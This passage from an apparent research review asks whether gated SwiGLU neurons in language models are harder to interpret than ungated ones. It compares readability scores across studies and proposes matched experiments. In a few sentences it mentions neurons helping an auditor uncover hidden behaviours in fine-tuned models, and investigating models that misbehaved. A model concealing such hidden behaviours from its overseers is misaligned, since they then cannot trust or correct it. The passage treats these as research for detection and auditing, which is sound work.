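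All four dense families have gated layers, so the table shows the effect of size but not of gating. The nearest comparison is with Nemotron-H, the 8-billion-parameter model whose squared-ReLU neurons output exact zeros 92.7% of the time. It needs at most 7.3% of its neurons for a typical token, with no increase in loss, while the largest Gemma 3 needs 21.5% even with the permitted rise in loss. The two models differ in many other ways, but the activation function must account for some of the gap, because GELU and Swish almost never output an exact zero. On this one measure, the usual gated layers probably give a researcher more neurons to examine.

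### Unusual text and complex behaviour

A description that works on ordinary web text may fail elsewhere. Shone and Dunlap cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. testingthewaters (2026) raises the same concern about the Goodfire studies in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* and asks which text they used. The post proposes tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. It also suggests requiring an explanation to predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

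The post contains no measurements, but the question matters especially for gated neurons because unusual text might produce combinations of gate and input signs that are rare in ordinary text. A description based on common cases wouldn't cover them.

Even a complete and accurate set of descriptions might not explain a model. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a large model has millions of neurons and that labelling them all would not give people an overall picture. Shone and Dunlap's results on factual recall are a small example, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so each one makes sense on its own, but a researcher still has to work out how they combine.

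Neuron descriptions contain useful information, whether or not anyone can assemble them into a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text and to steer what a model writes. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

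Anthropic's interpretability team has moved some way from trying to explain models fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from decomposing whole models towards work that could help safety within about 18 months, partly because the team needs to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. The team now also studies models at levels of description above single components, where it matters less whether a layer has gates.

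### What changed besides the gate

The table sets out the main readability scores. Only the last three are from gated models.

| Study | Model | MLP layer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Ordinary transformers, 1 to 64 layers | GELU | A person finds one rule for the strongest activations | About 35% of neurons |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | GELU | GPT-4's explanation predicts activations | About 1.7% of neurons |
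| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | ReLU | A person rates the whole range of activations | Median of 0 out of 14 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | SwiGLU | One main job per pole | About 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SwiGLU, in experts | A description identifies passages that activate the neuron | 95% accuracy |
| Shone and Dunlap | Open models, including Llama 3.1 8B | SwiGLU in Llama | A neuron doesn't write two unrelated concepts at once | About 99% of cases or more |

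The first two rows show how much the scoring method matters. Both cover ungated GELU models, and GPT-2 XL is within the range of sizes that Elhage and colleagues tested, yet one method found about 20 times as many interpretable neurons as the other. Raters also disagreed within the SoLU experiment, where one passed about 20% of the ordinary neurons and the other two passed about 40%. Because the results for ungated models differ this much, nobody can attribute the rise from 1.7% to 90% to gates.

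Model size is another possible cause, but the evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that its method worked less well on larger models. Elhage and colleagues' ordinary transformers scored about the same at every size. Cammarata argues that a larger network has room for more specific neurons, which should be easier to describe.

Better tools probably explain a good part of the rise. The agents that wrote descriptions in 2026 could run experiments on a neuron, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 read a set of passages and wrote a sentence. Running the 2026 tools on GPT-2 XL would be a simple way to separate the effect of better tools from the effect of changes in the models. If its neurons scored far above 1.7%, much of the rise would be due to the tools.

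There is also a theoretical reason to expect readable neurons, with or without gates. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression much more. In OLMo-7B, for example, 352,256 neurons write to only 4,096 entries. Superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile. The argument applies to well-trained models that use nearly all of their capacity, and it doesn't depend on the activation function.

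The 2026 results show that multiplying two readings doesn't make neurons unreadable, which was the strongest form of the worry about SwiGLU. Researchers have described many gated neurons well enough to predict their strong activations. SwiGLU could still make neurons somewhat harder to interpret, especially in the weak-activation and negative-gate cases that count for little in most of these scores, or it could make them easier to interpret.

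### Models that differ only in the MLP layer

Measuring the effect of a gate requires models that share their data, size and training settings and differ only in the MLP layer. The SoLU experiment comes closest among the readability studies, but it did not include a gated model.

Suitable sets of models have existed for years in research on performance. In 2020, Shazeer trained gated and ungated versions of T5 with equal numbers of parameters. The 1.3-billion-parameter models in "ReLU² Wins" were also matched with each other in data and settings. These researchers measured loss, task scores and sparsity, but didn't study what individual neurons represent. The second set offers one hint, since small networks were less accurate at predicting which neurons would be active in the gated models. That could mean that gated neurons follow more complicated rules, or only that their activity has no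 sharp boundary between on and off.

A comparison of gated and ungated layers can match them by parameter count or by neuron count. With equal parameters, a gated layer has a third fewer neurons, so each neuron may have to represent more features. If the gated neurons were then harder to interpret, the cause could be their smaller number rather than the multiplication. Giving both layers the same number of neurons avoids this problem but gives the gated layer more parameters. A convincing experiment would make both comparisons.

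The comparison would also need more neurons than earlier studies used. With 60 neurons from each model, as in the SoLU experiment, it would reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 400 neurons per model. At two minutes each, rating all 800 neurons would take a person about 27 hours, and longer if the rater examined all four sign cases of every gated neuron.
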